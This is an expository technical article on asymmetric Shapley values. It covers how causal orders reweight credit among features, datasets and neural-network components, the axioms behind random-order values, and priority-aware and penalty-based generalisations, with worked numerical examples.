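# Asymmetric Shapley values that follow causal order: crediting upstream causes in data and in neural networks

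## Dividing credit by order of joining, and what a causal order changes

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley published in 1953, is a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a joint result among the participants who produced it. It credits each participant with the average change in the result when that participant joins, taken over all the orders in which the group could have assembled. Machine-learning researchers use it to explain models by treating a model's inputs as the participants and dividing its prediction among them.

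An asymmetric Shapley value is a weighted version of the same average, with some orders counting more than others. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, proposed using the weights to bring in causal knowledge. For example, a person's age influences their education but not the reverse, so one might count only the orders in which age joins before education. Age then receives credit for everything it reveals on its own, including what it reveals about education, while education receives credit only for what it adds to age.

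### Players, coalitions and marginal contributions

A cooperative game consists of a set N of n players and a value function v, which assigns a number v(S) to every subset S of the players, called a coalition. A player is whatever receives credit. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (Rozemberczki, Watson and colleagues, 2022) surveys games whose players are input features, training examples or models in an ensemble. For instance, the value of a coalition of training examples is how well a model performs on test data after training on those examples alone. The parts of a neural network can also be players. If player i is not in S, its marginal contribution to S is v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), the change in value when i joins.

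The survey works through a game with three players, A, B and C. Alone they achieve 7, 11 and 14. A and B together achieve 18, A and C 21, B and C 23, and all three 25, while the empty coalition achieves nothing. If they join in the order ABC, A contributes 7, B contributes 11 by raising the total from 7 to 18, and C contributes the remaining 7. In the order CBA, C contributes 14, B 9 and A only 2. The contributions add up to 25 in either order, and v gives no reason to prefer one order over another, so the Shapley value averages each player's contribution over all six orders.

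| Order of joining | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | 7 | 11 | 7 |
| ACB | 7 | 4 | 14 |
| CAB | 7 | 4 | 14 |
| BAC | 7 | 11 | 7 |
| BCA | 2 | 11 | 12 |
| CBA | 2 | 9 | 14 |
| Average of all six | 5.33 | 8.33 | 11.33 |

In symbols, the credit of player i is

φ(i) = (1/n!) Σ_π [ v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P) ],

where π runs through all n! orders and P is the set of players ahead of i in π. Many orders put the same players ahead of i, so one can also sum over coalitions and give each S the weight |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, explain this weight as a lottery. Shuffle the players and see who stands ahead of i; the weight of S is the chance of finding exactly S there. The first factorial counts the ways to arrange the players ahead of i, and the second counts the ways to arrange those behind.

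### The four axioms

Plenty of other averages would also divide the 25 points. The usual reason for preferring this one is that it alone satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the credits add up to everything the full group gained, Σ φ(i) = v(N) − v(∅).
- Linearity: if one game is a weighted sum of two others, αu + βv, then each player's credit in it is the same weighted sum of that player's credits in u and v.
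- Null player: a player that never changes the value receives nothing. If v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every S, then φ(i) = 0.
- Symmetry: two players that add the same amount to every coalition receive equal credit. If v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) for every S that contains neither i nor j, then φ(i) = φ(j).

For the features of a model, efficiency means that the credits sum to the difference between the prediction being explained and the model's average prediction. Linearity lets one compute credits for an ensemble from the credits for its member models. Few people object to either axiom, but symmetry is disputed because it gives equal credit to any two equally informative features, even when one is known to have produced the other. Companeetz, Cifuentes and Abriola (2026) make the typical complaint in *Beyond Shapley* that two features can receive the same score even when one determines the other,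 although the determining feature is intuitively more relevant. Only one rule satisfies all four axioms, so any other way of dividing credit must give up at least one of them.

### Causal graphs and the orders they permit

A causal graph shows which variables cause which. Each variable is a node, and an arrow runs from each direct cause to its effect. In the formal version that Martin and Haufe use, every variable is a function of its parents (the nodes with an arrow into it) and of independent noise. No chain of arrows may lead back to its starting point, so the graph is a directed acyclic graph, or DAG. If a chain of arrows leads from A to B, then A is an ancestor of B, or upstream of it, and B is a descendant of A, or downstream of it. A topological order lists the nodes so that each comes after all its ancestors.

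If the graph for the same three players has a single arrow, from A to B, then three of the six orders put A before B: ABC, ACB and CAB. C can appear anywhere in the order because it is unconnected.

*How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (van de Wiel, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example with the same three permitted orders. The researchers predict relapse-free survival in colorectal cancer from genomic data, disease stage and background variables (age, gender and the side of the tumour). They place the genes before the disease stage because they consider genetic aberrations close to the root cause. Although the background variables correlate with both the genes and the stage, they can go anywhere in the order because the researchers take no position on which way the influence runs.

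Martin and Haufe stress that observations alone are generally not enough to recover the causal graph. Frye and colleagues judge the performance of causal discovery software highly variable, so they ask only for as much of the graph as the user knows. A user who knows only that one feature precedes all the others can require it to come first and leave the rest in any order, while a user who knows a complete causal chain is left with a single order. They also warn that incorrect causal relationships would cancel the benefit of the method. Companeetz and colleagues, in their own algorithms, use the arrows of a Bayesian network, a graph that encodes a joint probability distribution. They note that these arrows need not be causal, so using them is a modelling simplification unless the network mirrors the causal structure.

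### Weights over orders

To define the asymmetric Shapley value, give every order π a weight w(π) that is zero or positive, let the weights sum to 1, and replace the plain average by the weighted one:

φ_w(i) = Σ_π w(π) [ v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P) ].

Game theorists call any value of this form a random-order value. Setting w(π) = 1/n! for every order gives the Shapley value. Whatever the weights, the credits add up to v(N) − v(∅), because the credits within each order add up to that amount. Linearity and the null-player axiom also hold, so symmetry is the only Shapley axiom that can fail.

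The definition allows any weights, including ones with no causal meaning. Frye and colleagues single out two choices. The upstream-first value gives equal weight to every topological order and none to the rest; they call this the distal approach, since it favours root causes. The downstream-first value, their proximate approach, uses the same orders reversed, so that every effect joins before its causes. When no causal relation is known, both coincide with the Shapley value. Applied to the three-player game of Rozemberczki and colleagues, with A upstream of B, the rules give these credits:

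| Rule | A (upstream) | B (downstream) | C (unconnected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 5.33 | 8.33 | 11.33 |
| Upstream-first value | 7.00 | 6.33 | 11.67 |
| Downstream-first value | 3.67 | 10.33 | 11.00 |

A gains from going first because it adds 7 when it joins early and only 2 when it joins last. This gain depends on the game rather than the rule. In a game where A adds little until B is present, putting A first lowers its credit. C's credit also changes slightly, though no causal arrow connects C to another player, because the choice of orders affects which players are already present when C joins.

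A causal order rules out some coalitions. In the Shapley value, B's credit draws on four situations: B joins first (weight 1/3), after A alone (1/6), after C alone (1/6), or after both (1/3). Under the upstream-first value, B never joins before A, so only the second and fourth situations remain. Their weights become 1/3 and 2/3, as van de Wiel and colleagues work out for their version of the case. The coalitions {B} and {B, C} never form, which leaves only the ancestor-closed coalitions, those that contain every ancestor of each of their members. In larger problems, the causal order rules out a larger share of coalitions. Jullum, Olsen and colleagues (2025), in their paper on the *shapr* software package for computing Shapley values, give an example with seven features in three causal tiers, of one, two and four features, where 20 of the 128 possible coalitions remain.

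Credit means something different at each end of a causal arrow. The NeurIPS 2020 version of *Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige) states that if i always precedes j, the credit of i measures its effect on the output while j is unknown, and the credit of j measures its effect once i is already specified. The downstream-first value swaps these roles, which is sometimes what an investigator wants. For example, suppose a model predicts university admissions, gender influences the choice of department, and departments differ in how competitive they are. An auditor who regards department choice as a legitimate influence will want to know what gender adds once the department is known, and so will let the department join first.

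### What the value function measures

The same arithmetic works for any value function v, but the credits depend on which one is used. Two value functions for features are common in the literature, and they differ in how they fill in the features outside the coalition S. Under the marginal value function, v(S) is the model's average output when the features in S keep their observed values and the others take values from the whole dataset, regardless of the observed values in S. Under the conditional value function, v(S) is the average output when the others take only values that occur together with the observed values in S.

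The marginal version is much simpler to compute, and Jullum and colleagues report that it is still very much in use. It also feeds the model impossible people. In census data, as Frye and colleagues observe, it may combine "never married" with "husband". They adopt the conditional version for their own method, arguing that one cannot bring in causal knowledge without first getting the correlations right, and van de Wiel and colleagues agree that anyone who accounts for direction should account for correlation as well. (A different proposal, the causal Shapley values that Heskes and co-authors introduced in 2020, can leave the orders alone and change v, replacing observation of the features in S by an intervention that sets them.)

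When the components are parts of a neural network, such as layers, neurons, or the attention heads that pass information between positions in a text, v(S) depends on what happens to the components outside S. Under the ablation value function, v(S) is the network's performance when the components in S run normally and the experimenter replaces the output of every other component with a baseline. Under the restoration value function, v(S) is the network's performance on a corrupted input when the experimenter sets the components in S to the activations they had on the clean input.

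### When one feature determines the other

The case against symmetry is clearest with two features that carry the same information. Suppose that x₁ causes x₂ and fixes its value exactly, and that x₂ in turn identifies x₁. Year of birth and age at the end of the year, in a survey from a single year, are such a pair. Under the conditional value function it makes no difference which of them one learns, or whether one learns both:

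v({1}) = v({2}) = v({1, 2}).

Write g for the amount by which this common value exceeds v(∅). Whichever feature joins first adds g, and the other adds nothing. The Shapley value averages the two orders and gives each feature g/2, as the symmetry axiom requires. The upstream-first value uses only the order 1, 2, so it gives g to x₁ and nothing to x₂. The downstream-first value does the reverse. Frye and colleagues suggest that a user may well prefer the upstream-first result because x₁ is the source of the information, x₂ merely repeats it, and naming one feature makes for a sparser explanation than naming two.

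The equal split needs both conditions in this example. If x₁ is an exact date of birth and x₂ is only the year, x₂ no longer identifies x₁, and knowing x₂ alone may be worth a different amount, h. The Shapley value then gives h/2 to x₂ and g − h/2 to x₁, which is an equal split only if h equals g. The upstream-first value does not change, because x₁ still determines x₂.

The choice of value function matters more than the choice of weights. If the model uses only x₂ from the one-to-one pair, learning x₁ changes nothing under the marginal value function, because the procedure fills in x₂ without regard to x₁. So x₁ receives zero and x₂ receives g in both orders, and no choice of weights can move any credit upstream. Under the conditional value function, the upstream-first value assigns x₁ the entire prediction, even though the model doesn't use x₁.

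### Better for what purpose?

Efficiency fixes the total credit, so a causal order can give some players more only by giving others less. Whether the new division is a better explanation is a separate question, and the answer depends on what one wants to explain. Frye and colleagues contrast their method with work that treats the prediction itself as the causal process, running from features through model inputs to output, and that finds ordinary Shapley values sufficient. In that work, a causal link between age and education in the world does not matter, because the model simply reads both as inputs. Their own method is for people who want the explanation to reflect how the data came about. The contrast applies less neatly inside a neural network, where the computation has its own order and later layers work on the outputs of earlier ones.

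Martin and Haufe give two small examples that support opposite conclusions. Both assume the best possible predictor of a target Y, so that credit reflects what the features reveal about Y itself. In the first, a patient eats breakfast before a blood-glucose test for diabetes. The features used to predict diabetes are carbohydrate intake and the glucose reading, and both carbohydrates and diabetes raise glucose. The ordinary Shapley value gives a high carbohydrate intake negative credit, as if a large breakfast protected against diabetes, when it only provides another explanation for a high reading. The upstream-first value, which requires intake to join before glucose, gives intake exactly zero credit, which is surely more sensible.

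The second case is a chain. If X influences a mediator M, and M influences Y, the upstream-first value generally gives X some credit for what X reveals about Y before M is known. In the reversed chain, Y influences M and M influences X, as a disease influences a first symptom and through it a second. The only permitted order is then M before X, and X gets no credit because it adds nothing about Y once M is known. Martin and Haufe call this inconsistent, since X is informative about Y in both chains and loses its credit in one only because of the direction of the arrows. A doctor who already has the first symptom on file would probably accept the zero, but it would badly mislead a doctor who can observe only the second symptom.

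## What the axioms guarantee once symmetry is dropped

Besides allowing sparser explanations, giving up symmetry can remove an incentive to copy data. When credit is money, equal credit for equal contributions rewards copying. *Generalized Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem the copier attack. Suppose one seller's dataset raises a model's accuracy by g, and a second seller offers an exact copy. Either dataset alone is worth g, and so are both together, as in the game with two features that determine each other. The Shapley value pays each seller g/2. The copier can earn more by selling the copy under nine names. Each of the ten identical datasets then comes first in a tenth of the orders, so the originator keeps g/10 and the copier collects the rest. Lee and colleagues think the originator should receive everything, and she does if only orders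 in which her dataset joins before its copies have weight.

The value function cannot be used to tell who copied whom, because the datasets are identical, so a buyer needs outside evidence, such as dated records. If the buyer mistakes the copier for the originator, the true originator gets nothing, whereas an equal split would have given her half. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper by the same four researchers, mentions the related case of two people who both claim a major discovery. The order matters if one learned it from the other, but if they worked independently, neither has a claim to come first and equal credit seems right.

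This is also the argument for keeping symmetry when nobody knows the order. With two sellers, any asymmetric Shapley value is determined by the probability q that the first seller's dataset joins first, and that seller receives qg. Someone with no evidence about the order has no reason to set q above or below 1/2, and q = 1/2 gives the Shapley value.

### Three axioms are not enough

Without symmetry, three axioms remain: efficiency, linearity and the null-player axiom. Frye and colleagues write that asymmetric Shapley values uniquely satisfy these three. Every asymmetric Shapley value does satisfy them, but so do some other rules. With two players, take v(∅) = 0, write v(12) for what both achieve together, and consider

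φ₁ = p·v(1) + (1 − p)·[v(12) − v(2)]

φ₂ = (1 − p)·v(2) + p·[v(12) − v(1)].

If p lies between 0 and 1, it is the probability that player 1 joins first. If p = 1.5, the credits still add up to v(12), because the terms in v(1) and v(2) cancel, and both credits are still linear in v. A null player still gets nothing. If player 1 never changes the value, then v(1) = 0 and v(12) = v(2), so both terms of φ₁ are zero, and the same holds for player 2. But no probability distribution over the two orders gives this rule, because the number multiplying v(1) in φ₁ would have to be the probability that player 1 joins first, which cannot exceed 1.

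The credits can also fall outside the range of the players' marginal contributions. In a game where two players achieve a value of 1 together and 0 apart, player 1 gets −0.5 and player 2 gets 1.5, although neither player ever lowers the value or raises it by more than 1.

The missing condition is monotonicity, which requires that no player's credit be negative if adding players never lowers the value. According to Lee and colleagues, Weber (1988) replaced symmetry with monotonicity in *Probabilistic values for games* and obtained exactly the random-order values.

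Linearity and the null-player axiom force each player's credit to be a weighted sum of its own marginal contributions, with one weight for each coalition the player could join. If each weight is treated as a flow from the coalition before the player joins to the coalition after, efficiency requires the flows to balance. One unit leaves the empty coalition, one unit arrives at the full group, and at every coalition in between, the inflow equals the outflow. Monotonicity then rules out negative weights. For any player i and coalition T without i, consider the game that is worth 1 for every coalition containing T and at least one more player, and 0 otherwise. Adding players never lowers this value, so monotonicity means i's credit cannot be negative. That credit is exactly i's weight for joining T, because i changes the value only by joining T itself. A balanced flow with no negative weights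 is always a mixture of routes from the empty coalition to the full group. Each route is an order of joining, so each player's credit is a weighted average of its marginal contributions over these orders.

Without monotonicity, the three axioms allow any weights on orders, including negative ones, as long as they sum to 1. For example, the rule with p = 1.5 gives one order a weight of 1.5 and the other a weight of −0.5. This correction does not affect the method of Frye and colleagues, which starts from a probability distribution, but their three axioms alone do not uniquely determine that method.

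Other sets of axioms also lead to the random-order values. Clark and Montgomery-Smith (2018), in *Shapley-like values without symmetry*, keep efficiency and linearity and add "reasonableness", which requires a player's credit to lie between its smallest and largest marginal contributions whenever adding players never lowers the value. They prove that every such rule is a mixture of the n! rules that each follow a single order. The credits of −0.5 and 1.5 violate reasonableness. The 1999 paper *Marginalist and efficient values for TU games* (TU stands for transferable utility, the kind of game used here) derives the random-order values without assuming linearity. Its axioms are efficiency, monotonicity, the null-player property and marginalism, which requires a player's credit to depend only on that player's own marginal contributions.

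All these results describe a large family of rules. They do not determine the weights of a given rule, because with four or more players different weights can produce identical credits. For example, an even mixture of the orders 1234 and 2143 gives the same credits in every game as an even mixture of 1243 and 2134, because the same sets of players come before each player equally often in both mixtures.

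### Equal weight for every permitted order

In 1992, Ulrich Faigle and Walter Kern proposed a way to pick one member of the family for groups in which some players must come before others. When the precedence comes from a causal graph, their precedence Shapley value is the upstream-first value. *Information Decomposition Based on Cooperative Game Theory* (Ay, Polani and Virgo, 2019) sets out the value's axioms and uses it to divide information among sets of variables.

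Faigle and Kern allow only ancestor-closed coalitions, and their games assign no value to any others. This rules out the symmetry axiom, which compares what two players add to every coalition. If A must precede B, B's contribution to the empty coalition is undefined. Under the same restriction, the copier can join only after the original, when it adds nothing, so it is a null player in the restricted game and gets zero without any further axiom.

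To replace symmetry, Faigle and Kern define a player's hierarchical strength in a coalition S as the share of permitted orders in which that player comes last among the members of S. Their axiom applies to inclusion games, in which a coalition is worth 1 if it contains all of S and 0 otherwise, and requires the members of S to receive credit in proportion to their hierarchical strengths. According to Ay and colleagues, the definition uses the last place rather than, say, the average place because the last member to arrive decides whether S forms.

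In the earlier example with three players and one arrow from A to B, the permitted orders are ABC, ACB and CAB. If the group produces nothing until all three are present, the last player to join gets all the credit in each order. B comes last in two orders and C in one, so B receives 2/3, C 1/3 and A nothing. Under symmetry, each would receive 1/3.

This condition, together with efficiency, linearity and the null-player axiom, determines every credit. (Faigle and Kern combine efficiency and the null-player axiom into one "carrier" axiom.) Exactly one member of S comes last in each order, so the strengths in S add up to 1. The credits also add up to 1, so each member's credit must equal its strength. An equal-weight average over the permitted orders gives the same numbers, because in each order the last member of S adds 1 and everyone else adds 0. Every game on the ancestor-closed coalitions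 is a weighted sum of inclusion games, so by linearity the credits equal this average in every such game.

For example, in the game worth 25 points, the ancestor-closed coalitions have the values v(A) = 7, v(C) = 14, v(AB) = 18, v(AC) = 21 and v(ABC) = 25. The amount for each coalition is its value minus the amounts for all smaller ancestor-closed coalitions inside it.

| Coalition S | Amount | Strength of A | Strength of B | Strength of C |
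|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 1 | – | – |
| C | 14 | – | – | 1 |
| AB | 18 − 7 = 11 | 0 | 1 | – |
| AC | 21 − 7 − 14 = 0 | 1/3 | – | 2/3 |
| ABC | 25 − 7 − 14 − 11 = −7 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Multiplying each amount by the strengths in its row and adding up the columns gives A 7, B 11 − 14/3 = 6.33 and C 14 − 7/3 = 11.67, the upstream-first credits found earlier by going through the orders. The general formula is

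φ(i) = (1/R(N)) Σ_T R(T∖{i}) · R(N∖T) · [v(T) − v(T∖{i})],

where R(X) is the number of permitted orders of the players in X, and T runs through the ancestor-closed coalitions that contain i but none of its descendants. If the graph has no arrows, R(X) is simply |X|!, every member of S is last equally often, and the formula becomes the one for the Shapley value.

The result supports equal weights less than it may seem to, because hierarchical strength already counts each permitted order once. Anyone who doubts that the orders deserve equal weight will doubt the axiom too. Symmetry, by contrast, does not mention orders, so it is a real discovery that it leads to an equal-weight average. Another procedure that seems impartial gives the orders unequal weights. It fills the places from the front, each time drawing at random from the remaining players whose ancestors have all joined. This gives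 CAB a probability of 1/2, and ABC and ACB 1/4 each.

### Weights for individual players

Equal weighting also ignores differences between players other than precedence. A data buyer, for example, may trust some sellers less than others, or see more legal risk in their data. An older tool for such differences is the weighted Shapley value, which Lee and colleagues trace to Ehud Kalai and Dov Samet in 1987 and to later work by Nowak and Radzik. Each player i has a positive weight λᵢ, and a lottery fills the order from the back. It draws the last player with probabilities proportional to the weights, then the second-to-last from those who remain, and so on. Players with larger weights therefore tend to come later in the order.

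Coming late does not in itself reduce a player's credit. In an inclusion game without arrows, the last member of S to arrive gets all the credit, so each member's share is proportional to its weight. A player that duplicates what others contribute does get less credit by coming late, because the others have already supplied it. Lee and colleagues see this as an advantage, because a late place reduces credit for duplicates and noise but not for data that complement the rest.

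The weighted Shapley value works only for graphs in layers, where everyone in one layer precedes everyone in the next. The priority-aware Shapley value of Lee and colleagues extends it to any directed acyclic graph. For a permitted order π, let S_t be its first t players and M_t the members of S_t with no descendant in S_t. These are the admissible players, the ones that could have stood in place t. The probability of the order is

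p(π) ∝ Π_t |M_t| · λ(π_t) / Σ_{k∈M_t} λ_k,

where λ(π_t) is the weight of the player in place t. Orders that break an arrow get probability zero.

The fraction is the probability of drawing that player from the admissible ones. Multiplying by |M_t|, the number of admissible players, makes the permitted orders equally likely when the individual weights are equal. With players A, B and C and one arrow from A to B, the last place goes to B or C, each with probability 1/2. If C takes it, the remaining order must be AB. If B takes it, a second draw decides between A and C. Without the factor, ABC would therefore have probability 1/2, while ACB and CAB would have only 1/4 each because they involve one more draw.

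| Order | Equal weights, without the factor | Equal weights, with the factor | Weight of C raised to 3, with the factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0.6 |
| ACB | 1/4 | 1/3 | 0.3 |
| CAB | 1/4 | 1/3 | 0.1 |

In the 25-point game, raising C's weight from 1 to 3 lowers C's credit from 11.67 to 9.80 and raises B's by the same amount, while A's stays at 7.

Lee and colleagues derive the rule in two stages. To Weber's four axioms they add maximal support, which requires that a player with a descendant in an ancestor-closed coalition T receive nothing in T's inclusion game. They prove that the five axioms together allow only averages over permitted orders. For the key step, suppose an order with positive weight put some player j ahead of one of its ancestors, and let T consist of j and all its ancestors. The last member of T to arrive would be an ancestor of j, and it would receive credit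 in T's inclusion game, which maximal support forbids.

These five axioms still allow any probability distribution over the permitted orders. Lee and colleagues therefore assume that the probability of an order is a product with one factor for each place, partly because this form makes sampling practical. They require that, at each place, the chances of any two admissible players be proportional to their weights, and that equal weights make all permitted orders equally likely. Only the priority-aware value meets all these conditions. With the last requirement, Lee and colleagues stipulate the equal weighting that Faigle and Kern built into hierarchical strength. They say they chose it so that their rule would contain the precedence Shapley value as a special case.

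### Penalties for broken arrows

As a player's weight grows without limit, the player moves to the latest place in the ordering that the graph allows. In some graphs this has the same effect as adding arrows. No choice of weights removes or reverses an existing arrow, so a user who doubts an arrow can only keep it or delete it from the graph.

The generalised version drops this restriction. Lee and colleagues argue that priority is often a matter of degree. For example, an expert may have informative but inconclusive evidence that one feature influences another. For its 2026 meeting, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS treats papers that appeared before 1 March as prior work and later ones as concurrent, although two papers a day apart have nearly the same claim to priority. Priorities can also be circular. People who compare language models may prefer model i to j, j to k and k to i,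 so no order respects all three preferences.

In the generalised value, every pair of players has a number ωᵢⱼ ≥ 0 for how strongly i should precede j. The violation V(π) of an order is the sum of these strengths over all pairs that the order puts the wrong way round. If all individual weights are equal, then

p(π) ∝ exp(−β·V(π)).

The user sets β, which controls how heavily to penalize violations. At β = 0 all orders are equally likely, which gives the Shapley value. On an acyclic graph, as β approaches infinity, the probability of any order with a violation approaches zero and the permitted orders become equally likely.

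In the 25-point game, if the arrow from A to B has strength 1 and β ≈ 2.2, an order that breaks the arrow is one ninth as likely as one that respects it. The permitted orders then have a total probability of 0.9. The credits are 6.67 for A, 6.73 for B and 11.60 for C, which lie between the upstream-first value and the Shapley value.

The 0.9 can be read as 90% confidence in the arrow when there is only one arrow, but not in general, because several penalties interact. If a second arrow of the same strength runs from B to C, A precedes B in only 84% of draws at the same β. The method therefore only partly answers the objection about uncertain graphs, because users can soften an arrow they doubt but can't directly enter the probability that it is right. Someone who has probabilities for several candidate graphs could average the upstream-first values of those graphs, and the result would also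 be a random-order value.

The objection about cycles has a more complete answer. If i should precede j, j should precede k and k should precede i, all with equal strength, then the orders ijk, jki and kij each break one preference and their reversals break two. For large β the three better orders share nearly all the probability, so the user does not have to delete a preference.

With unequal individual weights, the formula keeps the structure of the priority-aware value. Each player k in S_t has a score e_k = exp(−β·V(k; S_t)), where V(k; S_t) is the total strength of the priorities that k would violate by coming last in S_t. The probability of an order is

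p(π) ∝ Π_t [ λ(π_t)·e(π_t) / Σ_{k∈S_t} λ_k·e_k ] · Σ_{k∈S_t} e_k.

This formula replaces the priority-aware value's yes-or-no test of whether a player is admissible with a score between 0 and 1, and replaces the number of admissible players with the sum of those scores.

Maximal support no longer holds, since every order has nonzero probability at any finite β. Weber's four axioms remain. Lee and colleagues again add a product form and a rule for the ratio of two players' chances, and they require the exponential formula to hold when the individual weights are equal. They defend the exponential on the grounds that it has maximum entropy among all distributions with a given average violation, meaning that it assumes the least beyond that average. This is a reasonable argument for using it as a default, but it doesn't establish who deserves credit.

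### What the user still has to choose

Under Weber's axioms, credit is an average of marginal contributions over orders. If the user supplies an acyclic graph and chooses to treat its arrows as binding, maximal support restricts the average to the permitted orders, and hierarchical strength gives those orders equal weight. The axioms do not establish whether the graph is right, and they do not determine individual weights or a value for β. Lee and colleagues recommend computing the credits over a range of these settings and reporting how much the credits change. They do not regard the settings as parameters to tune, because the credits are usually the final product, with no later task to test them on.

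The user also chooses the value function, which affects what the axioms guarantee. Under the marginal value function, the null-player axiom gives zero credit to every feature the model ignores, but under the conditional one such a feature may not be a null player and can receive credit. Monotonicity rules out negative credit only in games where adding players never lowers the value. A predicted probability can rise or fall as more of a person's features become known, so an asymmetric Shapley value can give a feature negative credit without violating any axiom.

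## When upstream parts gain credit and when they lose it

Going first raises A's credit in the 25-point game, but in other games it lowers the first player's credit. Using small games with invented values, we can calculate exactly how much credit moves and in which direction.

### Interaction dividends

The calculation is easiest if the value function is first split into pieces that each belong to one coalition. The interaction dividend d(T) is the part of v(T) that appears only when all members of T are present. John Harsanyi introduced the idea in 1959, according to *On Harsanyi Dividends and Asymmetric Values* (Dehez, 2015). For a single player, d(i) = v(i) − v(∅). For a pair, d(ij) = v(ij) − v(i) − v(j) + v(∅), the amount by which the pair's joint gain exceeds the sum of their separate gains. For a larger coalition, d(T) is v(T) minus the dividends of all the smaller coalitions inside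 it, including the empty coalition, whose dividend is v(∅). The value of any coalition S is then the sum of the dividends of all coalitions within S.

Now suppose that player i joins a set P of players who are already present. The value changes by the dividends that i completes, which belong to the coalitions that contain i and whose other members are all in P. These are exactly the coalitions whose last member to arrive is i. Kroupa, Vannucci and Votroubek (2022), in *Values of Games for Information Decomposition*, give this identity for a single order of joining. Averaging it over orders gives a formula that holds for every asymmetric Shapley value:

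φ(i) = Σ_T d(T) · Pr(i comes last of T),

where T runs through the coalitions that contain i.

Under the Shapley value, every member of T is equally likely to come last, so the members share d(T) equally. Under the upstream-first value, a player with a descendant in T never comes last among the members of T, so it gets none of d(T). The whole dividend goes to the members with no descendant in T, in proportion to their hierarchical strengths. A negative dividend lowers the credit of these same members.

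In the 25-point game with an arrow from A to B, the dividends and shares are:

| Coalition T | Dividend d(T) | Shapley shares | Upstream-first shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | A 1 | A 1 |
| B | 11 | B 1 | B 1 |
| C | 14 | C 1 | C 1 |
| AB | 0 | A 1/2, B 1/2 | B 1 |
| AC | 0 | A 1/2, C 1/2 | A 1/3, C 2/3 |
| BC | −2 | B 1/2, C 1/2 | B 2/3, C 1/3 |
| ABC | −5 | A 1/3, B 1/3, C 1/3 | B 2/3, C 1/3 |

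A's credit rises from 5.33 to 7 because A no longer bears a third of the −5. C's credit also rises, from 11.33 to 11.67, although no arrow touches C. The arrow from A to B moves B later in the order on average, so B comes after C more often. B therefore bears more of the −2, and C bears less.

### Redundancy and synergy in pairs

With two players and an arrow from A to B, the upstream-first value gives A d(A), while the Shapley value gives it d(A) + d(AB)/2. Coming first therefore changes A's credit by −d(AB)/2 and B's by the opposite amount. A gains credit if the dividend d(AB) is negative, as when the players are redundant and each supplies much of what the other does. It loses credit if d(AB) is positive, as when the players are synergistic and achieve more together than the sum of their separate gains.

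Four extreme games, all with v(∅) = 0 and v(AB) = 1, make the pattern plain:

| Game | v(A) | v(B) | Upstream-first (A, B) | Downstream-first (A, B) | Shapley (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both are needed | 0 | 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Either is enough | 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Only A matters | 1 | 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Only B matters | 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |

Ay and colleagues give natural examples of the first two games, measuring value in bits of information about a target. In the first, two inputs both copy the target bit, so either is enough to determine it. In the second, the target is the exclusive-or of two independent random bits (1 when they differ and 0 when they agree), so neither bit alone gives any information about the target, but together they determine it. A causal graph has no arrow between independent bits, so the upstream-first value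 would still split the credit equally. But if the user orders the bits for another reason, such as which arrives first, the later bit gets all the credit.

### One chain, two opposite answers

Two components of a neural network can count as redundant under one value function and synergistic under another. In an idealised chain, for example, component A processes the input, B processes A's output, and B's output is the answer. The network scores 1 if the answer is right and 0 otherwise.

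Under the ablation value function, if A runs normally but B is at baseline, A's output never reaches the answer, so v(A) = 0. If B runs normally but A is at baseline, B has nothing useful to process, so v(B) = 0. When both run normally, v(AB) = 1. The only nonzero dividend is therefore d(AB) = 1, and the upstream-first value assigns all of it to B.

The restoration value function starts from a corrupted input. Restoring A alone gives the right answer, because B still works and can use A's clean output. Restoring B alone also gives the right answer, whatever A does. So v(A) = v(B) = v(AB) = 1, and the pair has a dividend of −1. The upstream-first value now gives all the credit to A.

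The Shapley value gives each component one half in both cases. In a chain of k components, it gives each 1/k, whereas the upstream-first value gives all the credit to the last component under ablation and to the first under restoration. So a result that gives the earliest component all the credit is hard to interpret without knowing the value function.

The reversal occurs because ablation and restoration treat B differently when it is outside the coalition. Ablation disables B, so A gets no credit for its effect through B. Restoration lets B keep responding to its input, so A gets credit for its effect through B and for any direct effect.

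In this chain, restoring a set of components recovers exactly what ablating the same set would destroy. In symbols, with N for all the components and v(∅) = 0,

v_restore(S) = v_ablate(N) − v_ablate(N∖S).

When this equation holds, a player's contribution under restoration in a given order equals its contribution under ablation in the reversed order. The upstream-first value under restoration therefore equals the downstream-first value under ablation. The Shapley value weights each order and its reverse equally, so it is the same for both value functions.

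The equation can fail for components that work side by side. Suppose A and B each read the input directly. If the answer requires both, neither restoring only one nor running only one normally is enough. If the answer requires just one of them, one is enough in both tests. The sign of the dividend therefore depends on the circuit, not the test. But side-by-side components have no arrow between them, so a causal order does not change their equal split. The two value functions disagree about components in series, which the upstream-first value treats differently.

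### Bypasses and dampening

Few signals have only one route to the output. Suppose that A contributes a fraction p of the result directly and the remaining 1 − p through B, and that the two contributions add up. Under ablation, v(A) = p, v(B) = 0 and v(AB) = 1. Under restoration, v(A) = 1, v(B) = 1 − p and v(AB) = 1. With p = 0.3, the credits are:

| Rule | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Upstream-first, ablation | 0.30 | 0.70 |
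| Upstream-first, restoration | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Shapley, either value function | 0.65 | 0.35 |

Under ablation, A's upstream-first value is what causal inference calls its direct effect, and under restoration it is the total effect. The direct effect suits a researcher who wants to know what A does without B, and the total effect suits one who wants to know everything that follows from A's output. The Shapley value, 0.65, is the midpoint between the two effects.

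Two components can have a negative dividend even if they don't do the same thing. Suppose a downstream component C only dampens A's output. Under ablation, v(A) = 1, v(C) = 0 and v(AC) = 0.6, so the pair has a dividend of −0.4. The upstream-first value gives 1 to A and −0.4 to C. The Shapley value splits the loss equally, giving 0.8 to A and −0.2 to C. The downstream-first value gives 0.6 to A and 0 to C.

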